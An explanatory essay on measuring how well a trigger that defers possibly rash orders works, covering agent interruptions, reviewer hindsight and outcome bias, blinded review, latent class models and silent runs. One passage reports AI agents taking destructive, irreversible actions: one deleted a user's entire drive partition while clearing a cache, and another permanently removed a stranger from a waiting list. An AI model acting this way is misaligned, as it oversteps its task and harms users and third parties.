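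When an order goes to an AI agent, an evaluator also has to check why the user interrupted, because people often stop an agent over how it is doing the job. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 500,000 interruptions of Anthropic's coding agent, with the reasons classified by Claude. In 32% of cases users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. Only 5% were changing what they had asked for. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern among software developers who had agreed to share their logs. They interrupted the agent or pushed back against its work in about half of their turns, but redirected the goal in only 4.6% to 8.0% of sessions, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. An evaluator who counted every interruption as a withdrawn order would mostly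 be measuring the agent's mistakes.

Some people also learn what they want only by watching the agent work. Participants in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) often didn't mention a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent going against it. A pause before the agent starts will not prompt that kind of correction unless the notice shows what the agent is about to buy.

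### Slips and rash judgments

A slip is an action the person didn't intend, such as typing $150,000 for $15,000, while a rash judgment is one they intended but hadn't thought through. A slip technically meets the definition of a rash order, because a moment's reflection would have changed it, but it belongs in a separate count. Asking the issuer to retype the amount would catch most slips in seconds, so they are a poor argument for holding orders for three days.

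Planning errors are closer to what a deferral trigger is for, and their share in the hospital figures varies widely by type of error. Adelman found that 97% of wrong-patient errors were execution failures (slips or memory lapses), but that 62% to 69% of wrong-dose, wrong-frequency and wrong-route errors were planning errors. Most of these planning errors occurred because the clinician had not adjusted the order for the patient's weight, test results or other conditions.

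Clinicians caught 93% of the wrong-patient errors themselves, whereas pharmacists and other colleagues caught a substantial share of the dose, frequency and route errors. This makes sense, since someone who has misjudged a situation will often misjudge it the same way on a second look. The 76% figure for wrong-patient events is therefore a weak guide to rash orders, and the 86% figure for wrong-frequency events is a somewhat better one. Even that figure comes from clinicians whose work others routinely check, so an organisation whose staff never question the director should expect fewer reversals from the same number of rash orders.

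### Why recall is harder to measure

To estimate precision, an evaluator only needs to investigate the orders that the trigger held, all of which are in the log. To estimate recall, the evaluator also needs the number of rash orders that went straight through, and issuers may never reverse those orders. Spector and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their measures, which do not capture errors that reach the patient and cause harm.

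Galanter, Bryson and colleagues (2014), in *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors*, explain why the count of caught errors can be lower even where errors are more common. A hurried clinician is more likely to choose the wrong drug and less likely to notice the mistake after an alert. Emergency departments in their study had a lower rate of caught errors than the wards, which could mean that staff there made fewer mistakes or that they overlooked more of them. Similarly, Rzewnicki and colleagues could not explain why the retraction rate at a group of children's hospitals was about a third of the average elsewhere.

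The number of reversals also depends on how issuers supervise the work. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupted its coding agent in about 9% of turns and new users in about 5%. Experienced users approved fewer steps in advance and intervened later, so more of their corrections appeared as interruptions. Their higher rate doesn't necessarily mean they gave worse instructions.

In the extreme case, a stubborn issuer never reverses an order. Suppose one director gave 40 of the invented organisation's 100 deferred orders and reversed none of them, while everyone else reversed 21 of the other 60. Measured by reversals, the trigger's precision is 21% with the director's orders included and 35% without them. The director may be unusually careful or may never admit a mistake, and somebody else has to read the 40 orders to find out which. Breaking the results down by issuer at least shows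 whose orders need that review.

A trigger designed to predict reversals will also learn these habits. King and colleagues trained several models on 5.8 million drug orders, of which clinicians had voided 0.5%. When 10% of its flags were correct, the best model found about 20% of the voided orders. The share of all errors it found is unknown, since nobody could have reviewed millions of unmarked orders for mistakes. King and colleagues also caution that clinicians may have been more willing to void a student's duplicate order than a physician's. If so, a model could score well partly by learning whose mistakes colleagues are more likely to mark.

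### How deferral produces reversals

Because a pause can itself cause withdrawals, deferred orders will show more reversals than undeferred ones even if the trigger picks them at random.

The alerts that Galanter and colleagues studied show how this can happen. They appeared when a doctor ordered certain drugs for a patient whose record listed no matching condition, and were meant to get doctors to update the record. Doctors abandoned 2,410 of the 127,458 orders that set off an alert. A program picked out 731 cases in which the same doctor soon ordered a similarly named drug for the same patient, and reviewers confirmed 176 of these as mix-ups. Galanter and colleagues suggest that the alert forced a brief "time out" in which doctors noticed their own mistakes, though they didn't interview the doctors to check. The alert could detect a mix-up only through the missing condition, and many of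 the catches probably came from the interruption itself.

Irreversible orders widen the gap further, because people can regret the outcome but can't withdraw the order. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that tried to clear one project's cache and deleted the user's entire drive partition, bypassing the recycle bin. In another case, an agent removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore their place. A log of reversals will therefore omit some of the worst errors among orders that the trigger let through. For irreversible orders that were let through, an evaluator should ask issuers whether they would still give the order based on what they knew at the time. The evaluator should ask this at the same interval after issue as for deferred orders.

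Suppose that issuers in the invented organisation reversed 21 of the 28 rash orders that the trigger deferred, but only three of the 12 it missed, because the other nine had already taken effect. An evaluator who counted only reversed orders as rash would find 24 rash orders, 21 of them deferred, and report a recall of 88% instead of 70%.

Comparing raw reversal rates is just as misleading, because the pause itself can prompt reversals. Issuers withdrew or materially changed 32% of deferred orders. Suppose they did the same to 3% of undeferred orders, and would have done so to 12% of orders held at random. Of the gap of 29 percentage points, 9 would then come from the pause and 20 from the trigger's choice of orders. The organisation can't get the rate for randomly held orders from its log, but could estimate it with randomised prompts to reconsider. That rate may also change over time, as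 issuers who expect a pause take less care. One clinician in the studies that Garrod and colleagues reviewed described relying on the pharmacist to catch mistakes in hurried orders.

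## Asking reviewers to judge past orders without hindsight

When an issuer defends a rash order, the log shows no reversal, so reviewers have to read the order and judge it. Most reviewers will know or be able to guess how the order turned out, so an evaluator has to control what they see and measure how much the outcome still influences them.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias distorts people's sense of how likely a result was, while outcome bias distorts their opinion of the decision, even when they know the odds. For example, a head of procurement might end a supplier's contract over an accusation that turns out to be false. A reviewer with hindsight bias would think she should have seen at the time that it was probably false. A reviewer with outcome bias would accept that the accusation had an even chance of being true, but still think less of her for being wrong.

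*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes how the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. Fischhoff gave people a short scenario and asked how likely its possible outcomes were. He told some of them which outcome had occurred and asked them to estimate the odds that people who didn't know it would give. Their estimates for that outcome were higher than the odds the uninformed people actually gave. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the scenario they rated as relevant, so a reviewer who knows how an order ended may judge different facts to be relevant than one who doesn't.

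To show that outcomes affect judgments even when the probabilities are fixed, Baron and Hershey gave 20 students 15 medical decisions with the odds stated. In one, a man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70 but kills 8% of patients. His physician decided to go ahead, and the operation succeeded in one version of the case and killed him in the other. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Across all matched pairs, they rated a decision 0.70 points higher when it ended well.

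Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

In another experiment, people rated a cautious choice lower when they learned that the rejected gamble would have paid off. An evaluator should therefore also hide from reviewers any estimate of what would have happened without the order.

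Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be a fair clue to what the decision-maker knew, and that it is most useful when there is little other evidence. If a poorly documented order turned out very well, its issuer may have known something that nobody wrote down. Hiding the outcome from reviewers removes that clue, which is a real drawback of blinding. An organisation can recover much of this information by having issuers add a line of reasons to every order when they give it.

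### How far outcomes move reviewers

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass scenario with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated a physician's decision 1.81 on average if the patient lived and 0.45 if the operation failed. The effect size (Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of ratings) was 1.10 for physicians' decisions and 0.77 for patients' own decisions. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. In Baron and Hershey's original study, the effects were 0.53 and 0.21, but their students saw both versions, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it.

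Only 44 of the participants said that outcomes should not count. Even they showed an effect of 0.64, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Most of the other participants thought that outcomes should count, so an evaluator can't assume that reviewers will already agree with the rule, or that they can follow it if they do.

Professionals judging their own field do little better. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient had come to harm. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and showed each reviewer one of the two. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the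 reverse change raised it by 28. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 cases.

Every reviewer in these studies saw an outcome, so the results can't show whether good outcomes raise ratings of a decision or bad outcomes lower them. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) included cases with no outcome in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, a study of 191 Dutch doctors. Each doctor judged four cases, randomly shown with a good outcome, a bad one or none, and also estimated how likely a bad outcome had been.

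| Case, and quality of care as designed | Judged adequate: good / no / bad outcome | Estimated chance of a bad outcome: good / no / bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Headache, excellent | no significant difference | 7% / 7% / 8% |
| Abdominal pain, good | 88% / 84% / 44% | 20% / 15% / 32% |
| Trauma, below average | 43% / 31% / 9% | 32% / 32% / 44% |
| Chest pain, poor | 24% / 8% / 5% | 38% / 49% / 62% |

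Both biases appear in the lower three rows, and the direction depends on how good the care was. In the abdominal pain case, learning of a good outcome hardly raised the share of doctors who found the care adequate, while learning of a bad one lowered it by 40 points. In the chest pain case, nearly all the doctors already disapproved, so learning of a bad outcome could lower the share only slightly, but learning of a good one tripled it. The samples are small, and the tripling is less certain than the 40-point drop. If orders behave in the same way, reviewers who know the outcomes will call some reasonable but unlucky orders rash and excuse some rash but lucky ones. These errors partly cancel in the total number of orders called rash, so a badly labelled set can look about right.

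Choosing experienced reviewers does not reliably reduce hindsight bias. Years of practice made no difference in Plaum and colleagues' study, although Aiyer and colleagues cite another in which seniority weakened the bias.

Asking reviewers to explain their judgments doesn't remove outcome bias either. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) had 62 supervisors mark trainee doctors' reasoning out of 10. The trainee overlooked the same alternative diagnosis in both versions of each case, but this harmed the patient in only one. The average mark was 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient didn't, and the pass mark in the Netherlands is 6. The marks didn't change significantly when the supervisors wrote feedback and marked the work again. About 97% of their comments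 concerned the trainee's process, not the result, so searching them for mentions of the outcome would have found almost nothing. The bias showed only in the balance of the comments, with an average of 2.35 negative points per case after a bad outcome and 1.80 after a good one.

### When the outcome matters less

Some reviewers do resist hindsight. A survey in Iowa gave randomly chosen doctors short descriptions of malpractice cases and asked whether the patient should have been referred to a specialist. According to Relias Media's *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases*, 47%, 78% and 88% of family physicians would have made a different decision from the accused doctor in the three closed cases. When the researchers altered the cases, the answers depended more on how well the doctor had managed the patient than on how bad the outcome was. One patient with unusual symptoms died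 of a heart attack, but most respondents still thought his doctor had acted adequately.

Several differences could explain the conflict with Caplan and colleagues. The Iowa doctors judged a specific action, whereas the anaesthesiologists judged whether the care overall was reasonable and prudent, which leaves more room for a general impression to influence the answer. The Iowa doctors also read quotations from expert witnesses on both sides. Baron and Hershey suggest that a bad outcome affects judgment partly by drawing attention to the arguments against a decision, so reading both sets of arguments may have weakened the outcome's effect. Their evidence for this mechanism is mixed, because both experiments that tested it found it in some comparisons but not in others.

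Chance and the choice of cases are also plausible explanations. The Iowa researchers tested only three altered versions, and even in the anaesthesia study six of the 21 pairs showed no significant effect. The headache case suggests that a bad outcome doesn't change reviewers' judgments when the care is plainly excellent and the outcome is known to be rare.

Asking reviewers what they would have done with the order, and putting the case for and against it in the file, takes little effort and may help, but it doesn't justify showing them the outcome.

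### A review protocol

The evaluator should carry out the following steps in order.

1. *Freeze the file at the time of the order.* For the procurement order, the file ends at 5:40 on Friday. It contains the anonymous email, the contract and the signature rule. It should list the delivery records as something she could have checked, but not show what is in them, because a reviewer who saw that they matched the invoices would know that the accusation was false. The file should also end before any deferral notice reaches the issuer. A notice prompts issuers to write down more reasons, and deferred orders would then have thicker files than the rest.

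2. *Remove the outcome and the deferral status.* Someone who won't review the orders should do this, and should look for indirect clues, such as a folder named "supplier dispute" or a reply dated the following week. Replacing the issuer's name with a role also makes it harder for colleagues to settle scores.

3. *Mix deferred orders with undeferred ones.* Reviewers who receive only deferred orders know the status of every file. Reviewers who receive only orders that went wrong know the outcome of every file, and Plaum and colleagues point out that organisations tend to investigate exactly those. The evaluator should draw the undeferred orders at random (how many to draw depends on how rare the misses are) and allocate files to reviewers at random too. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, a plan for reviewing 4,000 hospital records, gives each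 of 80 reviewers a random set of 60 and has 800 of the records read twice to measure agreement.

4. *Ask for probabilities before verdicts.* A reviewer of the procurement order would first estimate how likely the accusation was to be true, and how likely half a day's checking was to change the decision. Only then would the reviewer choose between letting the order go, changing it, stopping it, and being unable to judge. Stating the odds first probably won't remove outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey found among people who had been told the odds. Its value is in diagnosis. If knowing the outcome shifts the probabilities, reviewers have hindsight bias; if it shifts the verdicts alone, they have outcome bias.

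5. *Insert files with altered outcomes.* These test files come in three versions, with a good outcome, a bad one or none, and each reviewer sees one version of each. Ten reviewers who read 30 such files apiece, ten in each version, produce 100 ratings per version. Suppose they call 45% of the orders rash after a bad outcome and 25% after a good one. The gap is 20 points, give or take about 13. The test only works if reviewers believe the outcomes, so they should agree beforehand to a study whose full purpose they will learn at the end. Altered files must stay out of the main count, and out of anyone's personnel record.

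6. *Report agreement.* The evaluator should publish how often reviewers agreed, how often they would have agreed by chance, and how many orders split them.

After each verdict on an ordinary file, the reviewer should say whether they recognised the order and guess whether the trigger deferred it. If reviewers recognise one file in ten, a 20-point gap on the test files would distort the overall count by about two points at most. If they recognise half the files, the evaluators should report that the blinding has largely failed.

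Agreement figures need some care when most orders are sound. Suppose two reviewers read 300 files, each calls 40 of them rash, and 30 of those are the same. They agree on 280 files, or 93%. But two people who each picked 40 files at random would agree on 77%. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

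Here it is about 0.7. Of the 50 orders that at least one reviewer called rash, both called 30 rash. This is the plainest figure and may be the most useful.

A significance test is a poor substitute for these numbers, because reviewers can agree far more often than chance predicts and still disagree on a large share of cases. *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988) reports that 42 anaesthesiologists who reviewed 48 mishaps agreed on the appropriateness of care, with odds of less than one in 10,000 that chance would produce such a result. In the Iowa survey, at least 65% of the doctors disagreed with one of the expert witnesses in each closed case, which is a good reason to choose several reviewers at random from the issuer's peers instead of relying on one eminent judge.

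### Orders that everyone has heard of

Redaction cannot hide the outcome of South Korea's 2024 martial law declaration from reviewers. They will recognise the case if the file mentions a president ordering troops to a parliament, and the order can't be described without those facts. The invented organisation's two gravest orders of the year pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Historians' and political scientists' ratings of past international crises also have this weakness.

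For these orders, the best evidence is what people wrote before anyone knew the outcome, such as minutes, legal advice and objections from the same day. Reviewers from another organisation or country may not recognise a less famous order. Failing that, the evaluator can collect verdicts from people who know the outcome, but should report them separately, alongside the gap found using the altered files.

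AI reviewers have a version of the same problem. If a language model was trained on text written after a famous order, that text probably included the outcome and years of commentary explaining why it was bound to happen. Participants in Fischhoff's and Baron and Hershey's studies could not follow an instruction to ignore the outcome, and evaluators should not assume that a model can without testing it. Using a model whose training data ends before the date of the order, with web search switched off, is safer. The evaluator can also give a model the frozen file in a separate session and ask what happened next. If the model names the event, or is right far more often than the file would allow, its verdict on that order is not blind to the outcome.

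An organisation's internal orders are easier to judge without hindsight because a model has normally never seen them, though it must still be kept from reading later emails. An AI reviewer can read all 2,000 of a year's orders without tiring. But several copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so counting their votes as if they were a panel of independent reviewers can make the combined answer seem much more reliable than it is.

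### Combining reviewers when none is authoritative

Majority voting gives every reviewer's answer equal weight, even if one reviewer calls every order rash and another is nearly always right. The evaluator would like to give the more accurate reviewer more weight, but identifying that reviewer seems to require the true labels, which nobody has.

In 1980, Hui and Walter showed how to get around this problem for medical tests. Their method is a latent class model, which infers a hidden category (here, rash or not) from the pattern of visible answers. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* (Rydevik, Innocent and McKendrick, 2018) describes the method for tests of tuberculosis in cattle. The method needs two imperfect tests and two populations with different rates of disease. For orders, the tests are two reviewers' judgments, and the populations can be the deferred and undeferred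 orders.

Each reviewer has a sensitivity, Se, which is the share of rash orders that they call rash, and a specificity, Sp, which is the share of other orders that they pass. Write p for the share of orders in a group that are rash. The probability that both reviewers call an order rash is then:

Pr(both rash) = Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p)

The first part covers rash orders that both reviewers catch. The second covers sound orders that both wrongly condemn. Similar formulas give the probability that only the first reviewer calls it rash, that only the second does, and that neither does. The four probabilities add up to one, so each group supplies three independent equations, and two groups supply six. There are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of rash orders in each group. The evaluator can therefore solve for all of them without knowing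 the truth about a single order. (A mirror-image solution, in which rash and sound change places, also fits. The evaluator discards it by assuming that the reviewers do better than chance.)

Used in this way, the model gives the trigger's precision directly, because that is the share of deferred orders that are rash. Suppose the first reviewer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and the second 70% and 90%. If they read every order in the invented organisation, their answers would look like this on average:

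| | Both say rash | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 16 | 10 | 11 | 63 | 100 |
| Not deferred | 16 | 88 | 181 | 1,615 | 1,900 |

The evaluator sees only these counts, from which the model estimates a precision of 28%. The lower row also shows that verdicts of "rash" are unreliable when rash orders are rare. Both reviewers call 16 undeferred orders rash, but only about seven are, so treating joint verdicts as the truth would more than double the number of rash orders in that cell.

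The solution depends on three assumptions. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* (de Bronsvoort, Bagninbom and colleagues, 2019) lists them before applying the model to a cattle disease.

- The two groups contain different shares of rash orders. This holds if the trigger works at all. If it is no better than random deferral, the shares are equal and the equations have no unique solution.
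- Each reviewer is equally accurate in both groups. This is doubtful, because a trigger selects large and irreversible orders, which may come with fuller files than routine ones. Comparing two departments instead of deferred and undeferred orders doesn't remove the doubt.
- The reviewers are conditionally independent. Among rash orders, knowing that one reviewer called an order rash makes it no more likely that the other did, and the same is true among sound orders.

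The third assumption is the one that reviewers of orders are most likely to break.

### Mistakes that reviewers share

Two blood tests can fail for unrelated chemical reasons, but two reviewers from the same office may make the same mistake because they have read the same news, respect the same people and dislike the same kinds of order. The model then counts their agreement as evidence that both are right.

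Suppose two reviewers judge only the deferred orders and, apart from one shared mistake, never call a sound order rash. Each independently catches 70% of the 28 rash orders, which is about 20, and roughly 14 of those are caught by both. Now suppose that nine sound orders ended in well-known disasters, and that both reviewers call all nine rash because of it. Each has now flagged about 29 orders, with 23 in common. An evaluator who assumes the reviewers err independently would estimate the first reviewer's sensitivity at 79%, because the first flagged 79% of the orders that the second flagged. The shared bias therefore makes the reviewers appear more accurate than they are. It also raises the estimated number of rash orders to 36, so precision appears to be 36% instead of 28%.

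When reviewers share a blind spot, the model still overestimates their sensitivity, but it underestimates the trigger's precision. Suppose instead that both reviewers missed ten of the 28 rash orders because those orders came with polished memos, and that each reviewer independently caught 90% of the other 18. Their true sensitivity is 58%. The model estimates that it is 90% and that there were only 18 rash orders, because the reviewers never disagreed about the ten they both missed.

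There is a hint of this in the anaesthesia research. In *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, Cooper reports a talk by Cheney, one of the researchers who swapped the outcomes. Pairs of reviewers who judged the same insurance claims showed fair to good agreement when the injury was permanent, but only slight agreement when it was temporary. Serious cases may be clearer to reviewers. But reviewers also tend to condemn care that ended in permanent injury, and a shared tendency makes them agree more often without making their judgments more accurate.

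A very precise result from a small sample is a warning sign. *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* (Pereira, Louzada and colleagues, 2012) extends the method to any number of tests and groups, and lets accuracy vary with characteristics such as age. It applies the model to six tests for Chagas disease in a sample of 90 blood donors, and reports a false-negative rate of 0.0002%, or two in a million, for the best pair used together. That figure depends on assuming that the tests err independently, but both tests in the pair are antibody tests of the same type from the same laboratory's kit.

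Evaluators can add terms to the model for shared errors. De Bronsvoort and colleagues add two covariances, one for infected animals and one for healthy ones. With two groups, the model then has eight unknowns but only six equations. Rydevik and colleagues note that such models need more than two groups and give less certain results. Adding groups isn't enough, because every group is a mixture of the same two patterns of answers, one for rash orders and one for sound ones, and new mixtures don't reveal the two patterns themselves. The evaluator has to supply outside knowledge, such as an earlier estimate of one reviewer's accuracy.

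Preventing shared errors is better than modelling them. Blinding removes the most obvious cause. Reviewers can also come from different professions or organisations, and pairing an AI reviewer with a human will probably lead to fewer shared mistakes than pairing it with a copy of itself. One reviewer might read the full file while another reads only the underlying documents, so that a polished memo can mislead at most one of them.

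### How many orders the model needs

Even when all three assumptions hold, the model needs a lot of data. Rydevik and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials at each of several sample sizes. With 50,000 animals, they could estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within about five percentage points. They used four groups because vaccination might change how the tests performed, and they expect a two-group design to need about half as many animals. If they had known which animals were infected, about 350 infected animals would have been enough.

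An evaluator with a few hundred orders falls far short of this. Margins of error shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so if 25,000 cases give a margin of five points either way, 300 would give about 46, which covers nearly the whole scale. A real study suggests that this rule of thumb is sound. It predicts a margin of about 21 points for the 1,473 cattle that de Bronsvoort and colleagues tested. They estimated one test's sensitivity at 85%, with a range from 66% to 99%, or about 17 points either way, with the help of some prior information. The margin for orders would probably be wider than for cattle, since roughly a tenth of the simulated animals were infected and only 2% of the organisation's orders are rash.

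With so few orders, the latent class model is more useful as a check than as the source of the main result. If it puts a reviewer's sensitivity somewhere between 30% and 95%, the data are not enough to determine how good the reviewer is.

Rydevik and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot using the best available reference, which for cattle is a post-mortem examination. Orders have no equivalent, but an organisation can come closer to one by having several people spend a day on each order, with complete records and an interview with the issuer. The invented organisation would need nearly nine years to collect 350 orders that such a group agreed were rash. With thirty such orders, it could estimate a reviewer's sensitivity to within about 16 percentage points, which is rough but far better than an estimate from the model alone.

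The evaluator can then correct the ordinary panel's count for its likely errors. The share of orders that a panel calls rash is made up of rash orders it catches and sound orders it condemns, and rearranging that sum gives:

true share = (share called rash + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the panel calls 28 of the 100 deferred orders rash. If it catches 80% of rash orders (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of sound ones (its specificity), the true number is about 26. The true number is about 35 if the panel is lenient, catching 70% and passing 95%, and about 17 if it is strict, catching 90% and passing 85%. The evaluator should publish the range of 17% to 35% alongside the panel's 28%, with the pilot results that make one end of the range more believable.

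## Estimating what deferred orders would have done

A panel can decide from the file whether an order was rash, but it can't tell what the order would have done. People who pay for a trigger usually also want to know how many of the deferred orders would have gone badly if nobody had held them.

### Two potential outcomes

Every order has two potential outcomes: the result if staff carry it out at once, and the result if the trigger defers it, whether the order then goes out late, in a different form or not at all. The effect of deferring the order is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe this difference, because staff can't both hold an order and carry it out immediately. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI models that pass some cases to a human expert, and much of its analysis carries over to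 orders.

The evaluator needs a written standard for a bad result. It should count losses caused by the order, such as paying the wrong supplier, and, for a deferred order, losses caused by the wait, such as a missed deadline. Each order then belongs to one of four types. The last column below shows what the evaluator would find if they knew both outcomes, with and without deferral, for all 100 of the invented organisation's deferred orders.

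| Result if carried out at once | Result if deferred | What deferral does | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Good | Prevents harm | 17 |
| Bad | Bad | Makes no difference | 5 |
| Good | Bad | Causes harm | 3 |
| Good | Good | Makes no difference | 75 |

Outcome-based precision is the share of deferred orders that would have gone badly if carried out at once. Out of 100 deferred orders, these are the 17 where deferral prevented a bad result and the 5 that went badly anyway, so precision is 22%. The effect of deferral is the harm it prevents minus the harm it causes, which is 17 − 3, or 14 fewer bad results per 100 deferrals. A trigger could have high precision and still have no effect if issuers always confirmed their bad orders after the pause.

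### Bounds that need no assumptions

The real log contains much less information than that table. Issuers reaffirmed 62 of the 100 deferred orders, but events overtook seven of those before staff could act. The other 55 went out as first given, and five went badly. The remaining 45 deferred orders never went out in their original form: the seven that events overtook, 18 that issuers withdrew, 14 that they changed and six that they let lapse.

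If late results show what prompt results would have been, the evaluator knows the answer for 55 orders and nothing about the other 45. Write u for the unknown share of the 45 that would have gone badly. Then:

outcome-based precision = 0.55 × (5/55) + 0.45 × u = 0.05 + 0.45u

Since u must lie between 0 and 1, precision lies between 5% and 50%. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives the general rule that, with no assumptions about the missing outcomes, the width of the range equals the share of outcomes that are missing, here 45 percentage points. More logs with the same proportions would reduce the sampling error at each end but wouldn't narrow the range.

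The usual shortcut is to assume that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that the 45 would have gone badly as often as the 55 did, which gives a single figure of 9%. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and it is hard to believe here, since issuers had second thoughts and stopped or changed 21 of the 45 orders. It is more plausible that the 45 were at least as risky as the 55, which raises the bottom of the range to 9% and leaves the top at 50%. By Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable, so the evaluator should publish the 5% to 50% range first, then any narrower range and the assumption it depends on.

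Researchers who study automated decisions call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates it with bail, where a court can't find out whether a defendant would fail to return unless the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem while advising a company on small loans. The company could check the AI system's decisions against repayment records where the system was stricter than the loan officers, but not where it was more lenient, because those loans had never been made.

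The same asymmetry matters when choosing between triggers. The log contains prompt results for all 1,900 orders that the current trigger let through. A proposed trigger might hold 40 of those, plus 60 of the orders that the current one defers. The evaluator can look up how the 40 turned out. If 27 of the 60 never went out, the range for the new trigger is 27 points wide instead of 45. The evaluator can calculate this range before anyone switches the new trigger on.

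An organisation can sometimes find out what a missing order would have done, for example by checking whether the price of a cancelled purchase later fell. Resolving any one order narrows the range for precision by one point, but if the organisation cares about the size of the losses, the choice of orders to investigate matters a great deal. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which examines average losses in the worst cases, concludes that it is best to rank hidden outcomes by how much ambiguity revealing them would remove for the cost. If five of the 45 orders could each have lost $1 million, and the other 40 no more than $10,000 each, resolving those five would remove 93% of the uncertainty about total losses.

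### When late results mislead

The range of 5% to 50% is valid only if the 55 orders had the same results late as they would have had if carried out promptly. That is a safe assumption for an order to repaint a corridor, but it is plainly false for the head of procurement's Friday order. A three-day hold would have ended after the $60,000 advance went out on Monday, so cancelling late would have lost the money that cancelling at once saved. The log would then show a bad result for an order that would have gone well without the hold.

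Errors in the other direction are just as easy to make. Staff may use the pause to check an address, warn a customer or find a cheaper supplier, so an order that would have failed on Tuesday succeeds on Friday. Prices can also change during the pause, and if news of the order leaks, the people it concerns may act first.

The evaluator should therefore check, for each late order, whether anything relevant changed during the hold. Suppose something did for 10 of the 55, including two of the five that went badly. Those 10 outcomes then count as unknown. Three bad results remain among the other 45 orders, and the range widens to between 3% and 58%. If the evaluator can't rely on any of the late results, the range is 0% to 100%, and the log provides no information about outcome-based precision.

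If orders held for three days turn out differently from similar orders held for one, the delay itself may be affecting the results. The comparison isn't conclusive, because issuers may take longer over difficult orders, but a large gap is reason enough to stop using delayed orders' results to estimate what those orders would have done without the delay.

### Silent runs

In a silent run, the trigger records which orders it would defer but lets them all go out at once, so the evaluator sees the outcomes that deferral would hide. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines the medical version similarly, with the tool running in the background on live cases while the hospital logs its outputs without showing them to decision-makers. If the trigger flags 100 orders and 22 go badly, outcome-based precision is 22%, give or take about eight points for chance.

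A silent run also catches faults in the trigger itself. *Development to implementation to evaluation* reports a pre-trial check of hospital software that sorted patients into four groups. Researchers compared its output with their own calculations for 25 patients. Four patients had missing vital signs, but the record system had filled the gaps with zeros and classified them using those values. After a correction, the software classified another 25 patients accurately. A trigger that treats a blank amount as $0 would let through every payment with an unfinished form, and a few weeks of silent running should reveal the fault.

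Hospitals have no agreed way to run these trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Their reports varied widely in content and even in the name they used for this kind of trial. Most gave common accuracy measures, including precision and recall.

The result of the silent run applies to live use only if nobody who gives or carries out orders sees the flags, and if issuers behave the same way once the trigger is live. If flagged orders start to move more slowly than similar orders did before the run, somebody has probably seen the list. If the number of flags drops sharply when the trigger goes live, issuers have probably learned to word their orders to avoid it, and the figure from the silent run no longer applies.

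The measure of a bad result must also be independent of the people whose decisions are being studied. *The silent trial*, a test of an AI tool for kidney scans, counted a child's kidney as obstructed if surgeons went on to operate. The researchers acknowledge that the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgment and the patient's preferences. An organisation that counted an order as bad only if its issuer later reversed it would have the same problem, and would again be measuring reversals.

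The ethical problem with a silent run is that rash orders go out even though someone has a list of them, 28 a year in the invented organisation. A silent run is easiest to defend for a new trigger, because nobody loses existing protection. Even then, a duty officer outside the evaluation should see any flagged order that could cause serious harm, and be free to hold it. Suppose the officer holds 10 of the 100 flagged orders, and 18 of the other 90 go badly. Precision then lies between 18% and 28%, depending on how many of the held orders would have gone badly. That is still a far narrower range than 5% to 50%.

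A silent run can't show what deferral would have achieved, because it records only each order's outcome without deferral.

### Random deferral

To see both columns, the organisation has to defer some orders and release others for reasons unrelated to the orders. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, prove a related point about AI classifiers that may decline to answer. If a classifier always declines a certain kind of case, its hidden answers on those cases could be arbitrarily bad without the data showing it. If every case has at least a small chance of an answer, an evaluator can estimate how good the hidden answers would have been. Similarly, if a trigger defers every order above its threshold, the data can't show what those orders would have done.

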